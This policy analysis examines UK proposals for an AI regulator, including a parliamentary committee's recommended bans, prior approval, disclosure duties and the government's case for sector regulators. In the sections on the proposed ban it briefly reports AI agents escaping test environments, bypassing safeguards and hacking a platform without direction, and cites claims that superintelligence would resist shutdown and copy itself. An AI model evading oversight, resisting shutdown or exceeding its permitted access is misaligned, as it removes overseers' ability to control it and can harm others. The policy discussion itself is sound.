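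One way to divide responsibility is to give each organisation duties that depend on its role. The developer of a general model could be responsible for the faults that only it can find, such as stereotypes in the model's output, and the company that adapts the model for recruitment could be responsible for how it defines a good applicant.

### Prohibited uses

The committee recommends banning AI for "subliminal techniques, emotional inference or inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data", as Rijo quotes its report. Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness. Emotional inference means guessing a person's feelings from their face, voice or other signals, as when software scores a job candidate's enthusiasm on video. Profiling uses data about people to predict their traits or behaviour, and biometric data records bodily features such as a face or fingerprint.

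The word "inappropriate" leaves much to be decided. The committee presumably does not want to ban banks from profiling customers to estimate who will repay a loan, or phones from using biometric data to recognise their owners. Live facial recognition, which the police use to look for wanted people, is much more contentious. Emotion inference needs limits too. The EU's AI Act bans it only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

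A public consultation would settle the details. In its press notice, the committee calls the practices on its list "potential areas for action", which is more tentative than the wording Rijo quotes. Any list would need updating. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), the EU added a prohibited practice to its AI Act in June 2026, less than two years after the Act came into force.

### The ban on systems that could evade human control

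One proposed ban depends on what a system could do, regardless of its intended use. Rijo quotes the committee as recommending a ban on developing and providing very powerful AI systems that "risk causing widespread and very serious harm", including through "the capacity to evade effective human control". The committee's examples are artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and artificial superintelligence, which would far surpass people.

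The ban depends on a system's risk as well as its capability. On a natural reading, a developer could still build a very powerful system if it could show that people would remain in control and that the system did not threaten widespread harm. There is no agreed way to show this, so the ban might in practice stop all such work for some time.

The committee justifies the ban by citing "very serious human rights risks", although most of its evidence concerns unfair rankings, intrusive cameras and people who cannot get a wrong decision corrected. The risks behind the ban are an extreme case of its general complaint that the law comes after the harm. A rejected job applicant can at least sue an employer, but if a system escaped human control, there might be no organisation able to stop the damage or put it right.

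Human rights law also requires states to protect life, which can include acting against dangers they did not create. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life in a case about a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip. It did so because an expert report had warned the authorities about that particular tip and they had not done enough about the danger. The comparison with advanced AI is weaker to the extent that experts still disagree about whether such systems would escape control.

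In December 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville known for arguing that nobody could control a superintelligent system, and Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the Wharton School.

Its chair, Sobel, has also campaigned personally for a ban. On 8 September 2026, the day before the committee agreed its report, he was due to present a separate bill on superintelligence to the Commons. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of a risk of human extinction, drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher rather than the government, and such bills rarely become law. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel argued that a superintelligent system built with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown, copy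 itself, and endanger the country that built it as much as any other.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, and create powers to monitor and control work towards it. The committee's proposed ban would also cover artificial general intelligence, but only where the system risks widespread and very serious harm. The government has already rejected Sobel's version. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers did not consider it the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. That was six days before the committee published its report, so ministers were not responding to the committee, but their position suggests how they may respond on this point.

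A ban of this kind would need a workable threshold. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that AI agents have already broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. In July 2026, an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human direction, according to So. If any escape from a test environment showed a "capacity to evade" control, models now in use might meet part of the test. If the phrase meant an escape that people could not reverse, a regulator might be unable to prove the capacity until such an escape had happened.

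Enforcement would also have to start earlier than it does for other products. Because the ban covers development, a check before release would come too late. The regulator would need to know what developers were training and how they used new models internally, which AISI has no legal right to know. Of all the committee's proposals, the ban would depend most on AISI's expertise and on someone having statutory access to models before release.

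### Prior approval and due diligence

The committee wants systems that pose a high risk of harming human rights, the tier below the banned uses, to be approved before anyone may provide or deploy them. It does not name the approving body in its press notice, but the AI regulator is the obvious candidate. "Provide or deploy" could mean one approval for the product, which every customer could rely on, or a fresh approval for each new use. A single approval would take less work but would take less account of local conditions. Separate approvals might require a regulator to examine thousands of employers using much the same software.

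The requirement appears stricter than the EU's. Under the AI Act, a company that makes recruitment software generally assesses its own product and declares that it complies with the rules, without asking a regulator for permission.

Organisations would also have to carry out due diligence, which means looking for risks to people's rights and taking reasonable steps to prevent them. How much they had to do would depend on their role in the supply chain and how serious the risk was. A large developer with access to its training data would have to do more than a small employer that bought a finished product. The committee aims to prevent "an unacceptable risk", so a company might meet its duty even if some harm followed, provided it had looked properly for risks and acted on what it found.

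Rijo reports that the committee thinks the EU's AI Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for the content of these duties, with changes to suit the UK. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check the quality of their data and keep technical records, and requires deployers to monitor the systems and assign competent people to oversee them. There is little experience of whether this works. Simmons & Simmons report that the EU has delayed its high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include recruitment software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. If Parliament passed a Bill before then, it would be based on rules that were not yet in force.

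### Disclosure and automated decisions

Transparency requirements would apply throughout the AI lifecycle. If a system can significantly affect individuals, groups or communities, the deployer would have to state that it is using AI and give what the committee calls "a full and comprehensible explanation" of what the AI is for. Sobel described it as fundamental to the proposal that people should know when AI is used in decisions that affect them.

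The duty would depend on how much a system affects people, not on whether a human has the final say. This would close the gap in the right to information that Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE pointed out to the committee.

A person can know what a system is for without knowing why it produced a particular result. A rejected applicant who is told "We use software to rank applications" would understand the software's purpose but couldn't tell whether the ranking was fair. The value of the new duty would depend on how much more people were told, such as which factors influenced the score and how to challenge it.

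The committee wants stronger UK GDPR rules for automated decisions, which would complement disclosure. A person who knows that software influenced a decision can do more with that knowledge if the law also entitles them to a proper review.

### A hypothetical example: recruitment software

An American company trains a foundation model on text from the internet. A British software firm adapts the model to read job applications, using a supermarket chain's records of past employees, and trains it to favour people who resemble those who stayed for at least two years. Fewer women than men stayed that long, because the shifts did not fit round childcare. The supermarket then uses the product on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Its recruiters look only at the 400 applications that the software ranks highest, which come from 260 men (26%) and 140 women (14%). One of the rejected women,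 who has spent four years at home with her children, receives a standard rejection email.

Under present law, nobody in Britain has to approve the American model before the software firm builds on it. The UK GDPR may apply to the company that trained it, for example if the company offers services to people in the UK, but its rules cover personal data and are not a general test for bias. AISI might have examined the model by agreement, but not for how it treats career breaks. The software firm has data protection duties because it handles staff records, and a careful firm would compare the results for men and women. But no regulator has to see the product before it goes on sale, even if this firm makes no such comparison. The firm's contract with the supermarket excludes liability for discriminatory rankings.

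The supermarket faces the most legal risk. The Equality Act forbids it to use a selection method that puts women at a particular disadvantage, unless it can show that the method is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Data protection law also requires it to tell applicants how it uses their information. The applicant gets the extra safeguards for automated decisions only if no human was meaningfully involved in rejecting her. She has a good argument that none was, because no recruiter opened her application, but the supermarket may reply that its recruiters supervise the process and can look at any application.

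To use any of this, she first has to suspect that software played a part. She can then ask the supermarket for her personal data, bring a claim in an employment tribunal, or complain to the ICO, which cannot award her compensation. The tribunal is much cheaper than the High Court, and once she has shown facts that point to discrimination, the supermarket must prove that it did not discriminate. At the start she does not have the comparison between 26% and 14%, because she knows only about her own rejection. The EHRC could investigate or support her case, but it has to choose a few cases from many. If she wins, the supermarket pays, but the software firm can go on selling the same product to other employers, and the American company may never hear of the case.

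Much of the effect of the committee's proposal would depend on whether recruitment software counted as high-risk. The EU's AI Act puts it in that category, and the UK could reasonably do the same, since the software's ranking decides who gets considered for a job. If it did, the American company would have to take reasonable steps to find and reduce bias in its model and tell its customers about the problems that remained. The software firm would have to check its own choices, including the decision to treat two years' service as the mark of a good employee. It would need approval before selling the product, and the regulator could ask for results broken down by sex. A trial on old applications might show the gap between men and women while the firm could still choose a different target.

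The supermarket would have a lighter duty to check how the product performed on real applicants, and would have to tell them that software ranks their applications. The woman would therefore know what to complain about and where to complain. The AI regulator could demand the software firm's records and look for the same pattern at the firm's other customers. If it found that pattern, it could sanction the firm and perhaps order it to withdraw the product, which would help applicants who had never complained.

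It might help her less than it helps them. A fine on the software firm would not give her an interview or compensation, and she might still have to go to the tribunal, though the regulator's findings would strengthen her case. The supermarket might also argue in its defence that it had relied on a product the regulator considered safe. And a check before sale could miss the problem if the old applications came from a company with better shift patterns, so detecting it would then depend on monitoring after the sale.

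### What the Bill would have to settle

The committee gives clear examples of low risk and a general description of high risk, but much of the AI in ordinary use lies between them. Software that schedules interviews, for example, is no longer just an administrative tool if it offers the best slots to the applicants it expects to succeed. The Bill would need either a list of high-risk uses, which is predictable but goes out of date, or a general test, which lasts longer but leaves companies unsure whether their products are high-risk. Someone would also have to apply the list or test, and the developers who know their products best have the strongest reason to call them low-risk.

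The committee's summary and press notice do not propose an appeals procedure, but a company that the regulator refused or fined would expect a right of appeal. A tribunal that could reconsider the whole decision would need technical expertise, while a court that could review only whether the decision was lawful would leave the regulator with much more power. Complainants would also want a right of appeal when the regulator decided not to act.

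The committee doesn't specify a budget for the regulator or who would fund it in those two documents. In the UK, Ofcom charges the companies it regulates, the ICO collects a fee from organisations that process personal data, and the EHRC depends on a government grant. Each arrangement affects independence, since a minister can cut a grant and a regulator funded by fees may grow close to the companies that pay them. The campaigners who signed Open Rights Group's letter asked for a body with "capacity, power and resources", and regulators who gave evidence in February also raised the need for more money, according to Computer Weekly.

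The same letter calls for a Bill with no exceptions or exemptions that would weaken rights protections. Police forces and the intelligence agencies would probably seek some, and a national security exemption could exclude several of the AI uses that most worried the committee's witnesses. The committee does not discuss exemptions in its press notice.

The Bill would also need rules for overlap between regulators. In the recruitment example, the AI regulator, the ICO and the EHRC could all investigate the same ranking. The rules would have to specify which regulator leads, whether one regulator's approval binds the others, and whether each could penalise the company separately. Northern Ireland is a further complication because it has its own equality legislation and some EU law still applies there under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement between the UK and the EU. The committee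 took written evidence on how that agreement might affect its work on AI.

The regulator may find foreign developers the hardest to reach. An Act can impose duties on a company abroad that supplies the UK, but a fine is hard to collect if the company has no British assets. The regulator would have more leverage over British firms that build products on foreign models. It could refuse to approve recruitment software if the developer of the underlying model would not hand over its test results, and the developer would then have to cooperate or lose British customers. This would work only if the UK market mattered enough to the developer. It would not affect a dangerous system that a company developed and kept abroad. The committee looks to international agreements on AI safety to deal with such systems.

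## The government's case for relying on existing regulators

Ministers have not said whether they accept the committee's proposal. The fullest official case against it is the evidence that Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026. The committee did not report for another six months, so he was defending the existing regime in general, but most of his arguments count against any regulator dedicated to AI.

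Narayan said that people too often treat innovation and safety as a trade-off, and that Britain will gain from AI only if people trust it enough to use it. On that view, a government that wants growth has a reason to deal with harms, but he differed from the committee's witnesses over how to do it.

### Regulating by harm

Narayan said that AI, like older statistical methods, was a general-purpose way of analysing large volumes of data. He called it a significant advance in capability, but not "some radically new magical thing". Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who then chaired the Commons science committee and was sitting in as a guest, replied that AI's impacts were new even if the technology was not, and he did not disagree.

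AI has no typical harm because it has thousands of uses. Software that reads job applications may discriminate, software that reads scans may miss a tumour, and a chatbot may encourage a teenager to self-harm. Deciding how much error to accept in each case takes knowledge of recruitment, medicine or adolescent mental health. A regulator that already has that knowledge can treat AI as another cause of a familiar harm. A new AI regulator would have to acquire the same knowledge or keep asking existing regulators for it.

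A law that applies whatever the technology also avoids arguments about what counts as AI. Lord Murray of Blidworth, a Conservative member, raised the case of a Department for Work and Pensions algorithm for finding possible benefit fraud, which turned out in 2024 to be producing discriminatory results. Narayan could not remember whether it was an AI model or a linear regression. The department had the same duty under equality law either way, and a claimant whom it wrongly investigated was no better off if the software was simple. An AI Act would have to define AI, and organisations whose systems only just met the definition would have a reason to argue that they did not.

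But the benefits case is also awkward for the government because the equality duty covered the algorithm and did not prevent the discrimination. Lord Murray pointed out that ministers learned of the problem because campaign groups challenged the department. Narayan concluded that departments must properly enforce the standards and contracts they already have. He said the government buys software on standard contracts with strict mandatory clauses and assesses the risks to privacy, security and fairness, but that such a system is only as good as the people enforcing it.

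Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, quoted the department's written evidence: "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". Narayan confirmed that this included government departments. When she observed that the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, he answered that private employers must obey equality law. That is a fair answer on discrimination at work, but the department's sentence also makes the organisation that deploys the system accountable, an arrangement the committee later criticised. Narayan said that data protection, equality and other laws also apply to developers in the usual way.

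Another minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, said in a written answer of 9 March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), that judges have always interpreted human rights flexibly enough to keep up with new technology. If so, Parliament need not rewrite the law for each invention. The argument is sound but limited, because judges can adapt the law only when somebody brings them a case.

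### Closing one gap at a time

The government accepts that existing law may have gaps. When it identifies a specific harm, it checks whether any law covers it and extends existing law if none does. Narayan's main example was chatbots that fall outside the Online Safety Act. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act already covered most of the risk from chatbots, but that ministers saw a "theoretical possibility" of gaps. The powers they sought in the Crime and Policing Bill impose no requirements by themselves, but would let ministers bring these chatbots under the Online Safety Act later without another Act of Parliament.

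He also said that ministers had made content about suicide and self-harm a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, so platforms must look for it and remove it instead of waiting for complaints. His other example was developers' criminal liability over child sexual abuse material, which shows that the harm-by-harm approach can also cover how a model is designed when ministers consider the harm serious enough.

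Ministers can add narrow measures of this kind to a Bill that Parliament is already considering, whereas the government had still not introduced the AI Bill from the 2024 King's Speech. MPs voting on such a measure know what problem it addresses, and the companies whose products cause the problem bear the costs. A general duty to respect human rights would cover far more cases, but companies would be less sure what it required of them.

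This approach has a weakness, because ministers can't act on a harm until somebody notices it. Narayan said that meeting bereaved parents helped persuade him and his secretary of state to act quickly, though he made clear that those families' experiences concerned the internet generally, not chatbots. Parents who lose a child can sometimes find out what the child was reading, but an applicant whom software has ranked 900th out of 2,000 has no such evidence, and ministers are unlikely to hear from them.

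### Fragmentation and the missing gap analysis

Onwurah told Narayan that witnesses throughout the inquiry had called the regime fragmented. He replied, in effect, that regulators do and should divide their work by type of harm. The privacy regulator protects privacy whether or not the threat comes from AI, and he hoped the equality regulator did the same for discrimination. A company that uses AI to process staff records may then have to deal with two regulators, but the same would be true if it used a spreadsheet. By this reasoning, having many regulators is a problem only if there is a harm that none of them covers.

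It would take a systematic survey to show that no harm falls through gaps in existing regulation. In 2023 the predecessor of Onwurah's committee asked the government for one, called a regulatory gap analysis. Onwurah said that Liz Kendall, the secretary of state, had since promised her committee legislation to address any gaps, and asked whether the analysis was complete. Narayan said he had not seen "a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'" The government relied instead on regular reviews of each regulatory regime and on what it heard from the public and campaign groups.

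She pressed him for an example outside online safety, and he described the process again without naming another gap. She then asked whether every regulator had reviewed its rules for harms from AI. He could not confirm this for regulators outside his department, but offered to contact them. She suggested that he was perhaps confident about gaps in his department's field but not in other sectors, and he replied, "I think that is right."

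This is the least convincing part of the AI minister's evidence. The lack of a survey does not prove that there are serious gaps, but the government's case depends on the claim that existing regulators between them cover the important harms, and the minister could vouch for only some of those regulators.

Responsibility within government was also divided. Another minister, not Narayan, oversaw how public services use AI. Each department was responsible for its own ethical standards, while the Government Digital Service, which supports technology across government, set common standards and was working on an AI playbook to share good practice. When Onwurah asked what powers the Service had to enforce the common standards, Narayan did not know and promised to reply in writing.

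### Checks after release and advice before it

When Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a risky AI system before anyone used it, Narayan pointed to the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets for automated decisions. Otherwise, regulators mostly judge compliance once a product is in use, as they do with other technologies. He thought AI was more like the internet than like medicines, which need approval before sale.

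Most regulation applies after a product is released, and for good reason. Regulators can ignore the great majority of products, which cause no trouble, and concentrate on those that do, with evidence of what happened in practice. The threat of a fine or a lawsuit gives companies a reason to take care before release. If officials had to examine every product first, harmless products would be delayed along with dangerous ones.

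Narayan said the government gains early knowledge of the largest models without requiring a licence for them. AISI's tests give developers a chance to reduce risks before release, and its staff talk to Ofcom, which has legal powers and can draw on AISI's technical expertise. Onwurah asked whether ministers would give AISI a statutory footing. Narayan answered that its access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that he had seen no reason to think changing its design would improve that access, though he would keep the question under review.

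Developers give AISI access because it is useful to them, and if companies already hand over their models, a legal right to demand them may add little in normal times. The right would matter when a company refused, or when AISI found a serious fault that the developer preferred not to fix. Onwurah mentioned a December 2025 AISI report in which testers overcame the safeguards of every system they tried. Narayan said he would never claim to be deeply confident about such risks, but was somewhat reassured by the quality of AISI's staff and its early contact with developers.

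A regime that acts mainly after release also needs effective remedies. Lord Murray asked whether the existing ones were sufficient. Narayan listed claims for compensation in the courts, complaints to the ICO about personal data, and employment law. Under the Online Safety Act, individuals and approved organisations can also report harmful content, and Ofcom can pursue failures in a platform's systems. Narayan conceded that some of these routes work much better than others.

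Lord Murray wondered whether existing regulators could cope with harm on a massive scale. Narayan said he worried that offenders would automate faster than the people trying to stop them. His answer was to strengthen regulators, and he cited a new fund for their AI capabilities and the growing number of machine learning engineers at Ofcom. More staff would help a regulator investigate a faulty product but would do less for someone who has to pay for a court case. Narayan left the question of whether the courts were adequate to his colleagues at the Ministry of Justice.

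### Rules that can keep up

Narayan also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "static forms of regulation" might not suit a technology that changes so quickly. His answer includes the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit that helps regulators adapt to new technology, and the planned AI Growth Lab, which would be a sandbox (a supervised trial under relaxed rules).

Suppose a rule requires a qualified person to carry out every step of a procedure, and a company believes its software could safely do one of them. A sandbox would let the company test this belief in a limited trial, which it could not lawfully do otherwise. The regulator could use the results to decide whether to keep, change or drop the rule. The government would then legislate using evidence about the product instead of guesses.

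Peter Swallow, a Labour member, asked what would happen to human rights while rules were relaxed. Narayan said the government's consultation had asked for views on red lines, meaning protections that no trial could suspend, and that human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property were uppermost in his mind. Lord Alton, the chair, understood that human rights rules would stay in force in a sandbox, but asked whether anyone would test the systems there for risks to those rights. Without such tests, even with those rules in force, a company might not learn whether its software treats women worse than men. Narayan could not yet say, because the government had not finished designing the lab, and he promised to write once it had.

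The minister used similar reasoning to defend the Data (Use and Access) Act, which several of the committee's witnesses had criticised. Chakrabarti said that the old restrictions on automated decisions now applied only to the most sensitive personal data. Narayan did not dispute that the Act had widened the use of such decisions. He said the government had thought it wrong to prescribe in legislation where organisations could use a new technology, and had chosen instead to protect people wherever organisations did use it. People still have the right to know when a machine alone has made a decision about them, to contest it and to have a human intervene.

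It is coherent to rely on safeguards such as a right to contest a decision, because they would not date as quickly as a list of permitted uses. This approach makes enforcement more important, as Narayan acknowledged. But when Lord Murray asked how anyone monitored these safeguards in practice, the minister said the question was outside his knowledge and offered to reply in writing.

Narayan relied on guidance in the same way for the national data library, a programme costing over £100 million to make public datasets available for research. The library's guidelines include human oversight at key stages and a duty to prevent bias. When Lord Sewell of Sanderstead asked if he was really happy with them, Narayan said they were untested because the library was very new.

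Guidance and sandboxes are easier to revise than an Act, but so are the codes of practice on which the committee's plan relies.

### What the technology companies told the committee

Google, Meta and Microsoft broadly supported the government's approach. All three develop AI models and would have new duties under the committee's Bill, so their support is weak evidence that the current regime protects rights. Their reasons still deserve attention, and Microsoft's representative asked for something ministers have not offered.

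Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 21 January 2026. She founded the company's human rights programme, according to the committee's *Google questioned on AI responsibilities and human rights impacts* (2026). In the uncorrected transcript, she advised that anyone designing new rules should first check that a gap exists, because "anything that is illegal without AI is also illegal with AI". Otherwise Parliament might duplicate existing laws. The advice is sensible, but following it requires a gap analysis, which Narayan could not produce a month later.

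Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws, a Labour peer and barrister, asked Walden who is responsible if an accountant uses AI to work out a client's tax and tells the client to pay £5,000 that is not owed. Walden replied that the bodies overseeing tax advisers should decide how their members use AI, because the right rules for tax may differ from those for law or finance. This sector-based approach leaves the accountant, rather than the company that built the model, to answer for the mistake. Kennedy later asked why those who make the profits should not be held responsible. Walden said that responsibility should vary with each organisation's relation to the harm.

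Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February, just before the minister. He said the UK, unlike some other places, was right to use the expertise of existing government agencies, since AI would become part of almost every sector. He also praised AISI. Asked who should be liable when a model gives bad legal advice or manipulates a vulnerable person, he said he was glad it was not his job to decide, but he expected a court to ask who had been "in the best position to guard against" the harm. The committee later based its recommendations on a similar principle.

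Sherman's evidence also bears on whether British rules can influence a global company. He said Meta does not build a separate model for each country, so its models need a consistent worldwide approach. But he also said Meta had built tools to give people access to their data because the law in the UK and some other places required it, and had then offered those tools everywhere.

Ginny Badanes of Microsoft called the UK's approach "a sensible start". She thought strong regulatory frameworks would increase public trust if they were proportionate to the risk. She also thought people deserve to know when AI has materially shaped a decision about a job. Sir Desmond Swayne asked each company what it would recommend if it were the committee. Walden wanted Britain to keep its sector-specific approach and write respect for human rights explicitly into its rules. Sherman wanted governments and companies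 to work together more on technical tests, and wanted developers to be encouraged to train models on representative data. Badanes proposed "interoperable risk-based obligations" for high-impact and high-capability AI systems, and better labelling of AI-generated content.

Obligations based on a system's capability regulate AI itself, whichever sector uses it, so Badanes was closer to the committee's eventual Bill than to Narayan's position, although she did not ask for a new regulator. She used "interoperable" to mean compatible with other countries' rules. Her company has an interest in this too, because common rules save money for a business that sells in many countries. She admitted that large companies would "figure it out" even if rules differed. Smaller competitors might find that harder.

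### The Burnham government

Ministers had moved away from a general AI Bill before Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. According to *AI*, a campaign page by the charity Glitch, the King's Speech earlier that year contained no AI Bill, but announced a Regulating for Growth Bill that would strengthen regulators' duty to consider growth. This bill fits Narayan's preference for existing regulators, but it would also make them give more weight to the economic benefits of the products they supervise.

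Burnham promoted Narayan and broke up the science and technology department. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, reported that an urgent question in the Lords had put ministers under pressure to clarify their AI funding and strategy.

Since then the government has neither repeated the February case in full nor abandoned it. On 16 September, two days after the committee's report came out, Liam Byrne wrote to Narayan about AI regulation. Narayan replied a week later that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, but had set out the government's approach in an article for *The Times*. He called the safety and security of the British people the "overriding priority" and said ministers were examining how existing institutions and the regulatory framework "need to respond". He thereby accepted that something may have to change, but did not commit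 the government to any particular change. His letter did not mention human rights or the committee's report.

In October, Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that Narayan wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" (roughly, the belief that AI will bring prosperity) and "doomerism" (roughly, the belief that it will bring disaster). A week later, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government that presented itself as a global leader but was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

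The risks the government emphasises have shifted. In February, Narayan, just back from an AI summit in New Delhi, welcomed its attention to child safety and violence against women instead of "abstract, very long-term questions". By 30 November, Burnham was telling the Liaison Committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Two days later, Barker (2026) wrote in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the prime minister wanted Britain "in the driving seat" in a year that would be hugely important for AI regulation.

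The harm-by-harm method is badly suited to the danger Burnham described. A minister can extend the Online Safety Act once there is evidence that chatbots are harming children, but cannot sensibly wait for a system to escape human control before deciding who is responsible for preventing that. If the government legislates, it therefore has a stronger reason to start with the most advanced developers than with recruitment software or facial recognition. Under its February reasoning, it could leave those uses to the ICO, the equality regulator and the courts.

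### The overdue response

On 17 November 2026, three days after the government missed its deadline for replying to the committee, ten leaders of campaign groups and research bodies wrote to Burnham and copied in Narayan. Open Rights Group later posted the letter on its website. The signatories included the heads of Glitch, Big Brother Watch and the Public Law Project, Privacy International's director of strategy, and Gina Neff, who directs the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. Privacy International says the deadline passed "with no commitments".

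The writers feared that the silence reflected a wider habit of overlooking human rights in AI policy. They reminded Burnham that he had promised the Labour conference to be "clear-eyed" about AI's risks. They wanted an AI Bill to provide for a well-resourced independent oversight body, place mandatory obligations on organisations across the AI lifecycle, ban technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights, and ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI. They also wanted it to contain no exemptions that weaken rights.

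Ratifying the convention is the request ministers could most easily grant. Narayan had seen no significant obstacle to it, and Lloyd said in a written answer in March that the government would implement the convention through "our existing human rights framework and sector-led regulation". The government could therefore ratify it and still refuse the other four requests. An independent oversight body is much harder to reconcile with the February evidence, unless ministers confined it to coordinating existing regulators or supervising the few companies that build frontier AI.

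## Other proposals: coordination, a central authority, or a regulator for frontier AI

Parliament has heard at least three designs that fall between the committee's single AI regulator and the government's reliance on existing ones. They differ mainly in who could give orders and to whom. Ministers could give existing regulators more money and have them cooperate more closely. They could add a small central authority to look for gaps and keep the regulators consistent. Or they could leave most uses of AI to existing law and regulate the few companies that build frontier AI.

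### Funding and coordinating existing regulators

When Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti told them that much of the committee's evidence favoured a regulator or oversight body specific to AI. She compared AI with the medicines industry, which she said does enormous good but which no developed country would leave without its own regulator. According to the uncorrected transcript, none of the three witnesses endorsed a single AI regulator or rejected the idea outright.

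Andrew Breeze of Ofcom thought the right approach depended on what AI most resembles. If it is a general-purpose technology like electricity, governments would normally leave it to regulators in the sectors where its effects are most acute. If it is more like a medicine, it may need something more specific. Breeze did not choose between the two, but said that if there were a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to "delegate to us where something was in our expertise".

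On those terms Ofcom would keep most of its current AI work, and the new body would handle disputed cases and fields that no regulator covers. Breeze's example was a chatbot that might be either a companion or a therapist. A therapy chatbot may count as a medical device, which the medicines regulator oversees, while a companion chatbot may fall under the Online Safety Act. A lonely teenager could use the same chatbot for both purposes, so somebody would have to decide which regulator acts.

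Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC said that AI "is not one thing", since a facial recognition camera and ChatGPT raise different problems. She wanted the government to start by funding existing regulators properly, including for joint work, but did not rule out new regulation. She said the EHRC can work with strong regulators in healthcare, but that regulation is weaker in social security. She said the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of those cases they had not left permanently. Some might have returned across the Irish land border, which the data did not capture.

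William Malcolm of the ICO did not say whether he favoured a single regulator, but he accepted that there were "open questions around foundation models". The ICO can regulate these models only where they involve personal data.

Existing regulators have an interest in keeping their own territory, so their caution about a new one is not neutral evidence. But they have a good argument that they can act sooner. A new regulator would need an Act, a board, staff and codes of practice before it could investigate anything, whereas the EHRC can already demand the data behind a system that seems to discriminate. Stephenson said that in dealing with biased AI she lacked capacity more than powers. The EHRC recently supported a case brought by an Uber Eats driver who could not log in to work because facial recognition software did not recognise him. He could not have afforded the case alone. With more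 money, the EHRC could support more people like him under the present law.

In the Lords debate of 4 June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Lord Harper, a Conservative peer and former minister, opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted a short Act giving existing regulators a legal duty to adopt a set of AI principles, and feared that anything more ambitious would take as long as the Online Safety Act. Lord Markham, also a Conservative, thought it impossible for one regulator to cover business, health, education, defence and the media. He thought it much more manageable to make each regulator responsible for AI in its own area.

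The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics in public office, reached a similar conclusion in 2020 after reviewing the use of AI by public bodies. Most contributors to the review told it that a single AI regulator was impractical. Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”* reports that the committee decided the UK did not need a new AI regulator, because it would "inevitably overlap" with existing regulators, which would have to deal with AI in their own fields anyway.

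That conclusion helps the government less than it seems to, because the standards committee also thought existing regulators were unlikely to cope without guidance from a central body. It wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body within government, to become independent by statute, identify gaps in regulation and advise the regulators. No government did this, and in 2024 ministers renamed the centre and kept it as a unit of the science department. The standards committee also wrote before ChatGPT, when most AI in public services did one job in one field. Its point about overlap is weaker for foundation models, because no existing regulator covers their development as a whole.

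Regulators could also share experts. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* proposes a hub at a politically independent institution, which would bring regulators together on common problems, study how the organisations they regulate use AI, and map risks and gaps. A small regulator that couldn't afford its own machine learning team could then borrow one. Ministers could set up the hub quickly because it would need no power over companies.

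Cooperation of this kind is voluntary, however, and it gets harder as more regulators join. Partly for this reason, Breeze said that four members was "about right" for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In January 2026 the government asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. There are 171 possible pairs among 19 regulators, compared with six among four. They could not all rely on the informal contact that Ofcom and the ICO get from sharing an office.

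Extra money also cannot help where no regulator exists. The rejected applicant in the recruitment example might benefit if the EHRC could afford more investigations, but recruitment would still have no regulator with a duty to watch what employers and software firms do. Lord Harper's Act would not change that, because the duty he proposes would apply only to existing regulators.

### A light central authority

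Lord Holmes has proposed a body whose main job would be to find such gaps. He is a Conservative peer, and his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would require ministers to create an AI Authority. The text in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* gives it eleven functions, several of which concern other regulators. The AI Authority would:

- ensure that regulators take account of AI and approach it consistently
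- analyse gaps in their responsibilities
- coordinate a review of existing laws, including those on product safety, privacy and consumer protection
- assess risks from AI across the economy and look out for new ones
- accredit independent auditors of AI systems

It would also support sandboxes, inform businesses and the public about AI, promote compatibility with foreign rules, and monitor how well the arrangement works.

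Holmes (2026) argued in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* that the present approach leaves some fields to regulators without AI expertise and others with no competent regulator. In the June debate he asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd, what happens in a field with no competent regulator, and how anyone could ensure consistency without a "guiding mind". She replied that regulation has to balance consistency with what suits each context, and that consistency is not always the most important principle. Her answer is reasonable for energy and finance, which have regulators with different aims, but she did not say who would act where there was no regulator.

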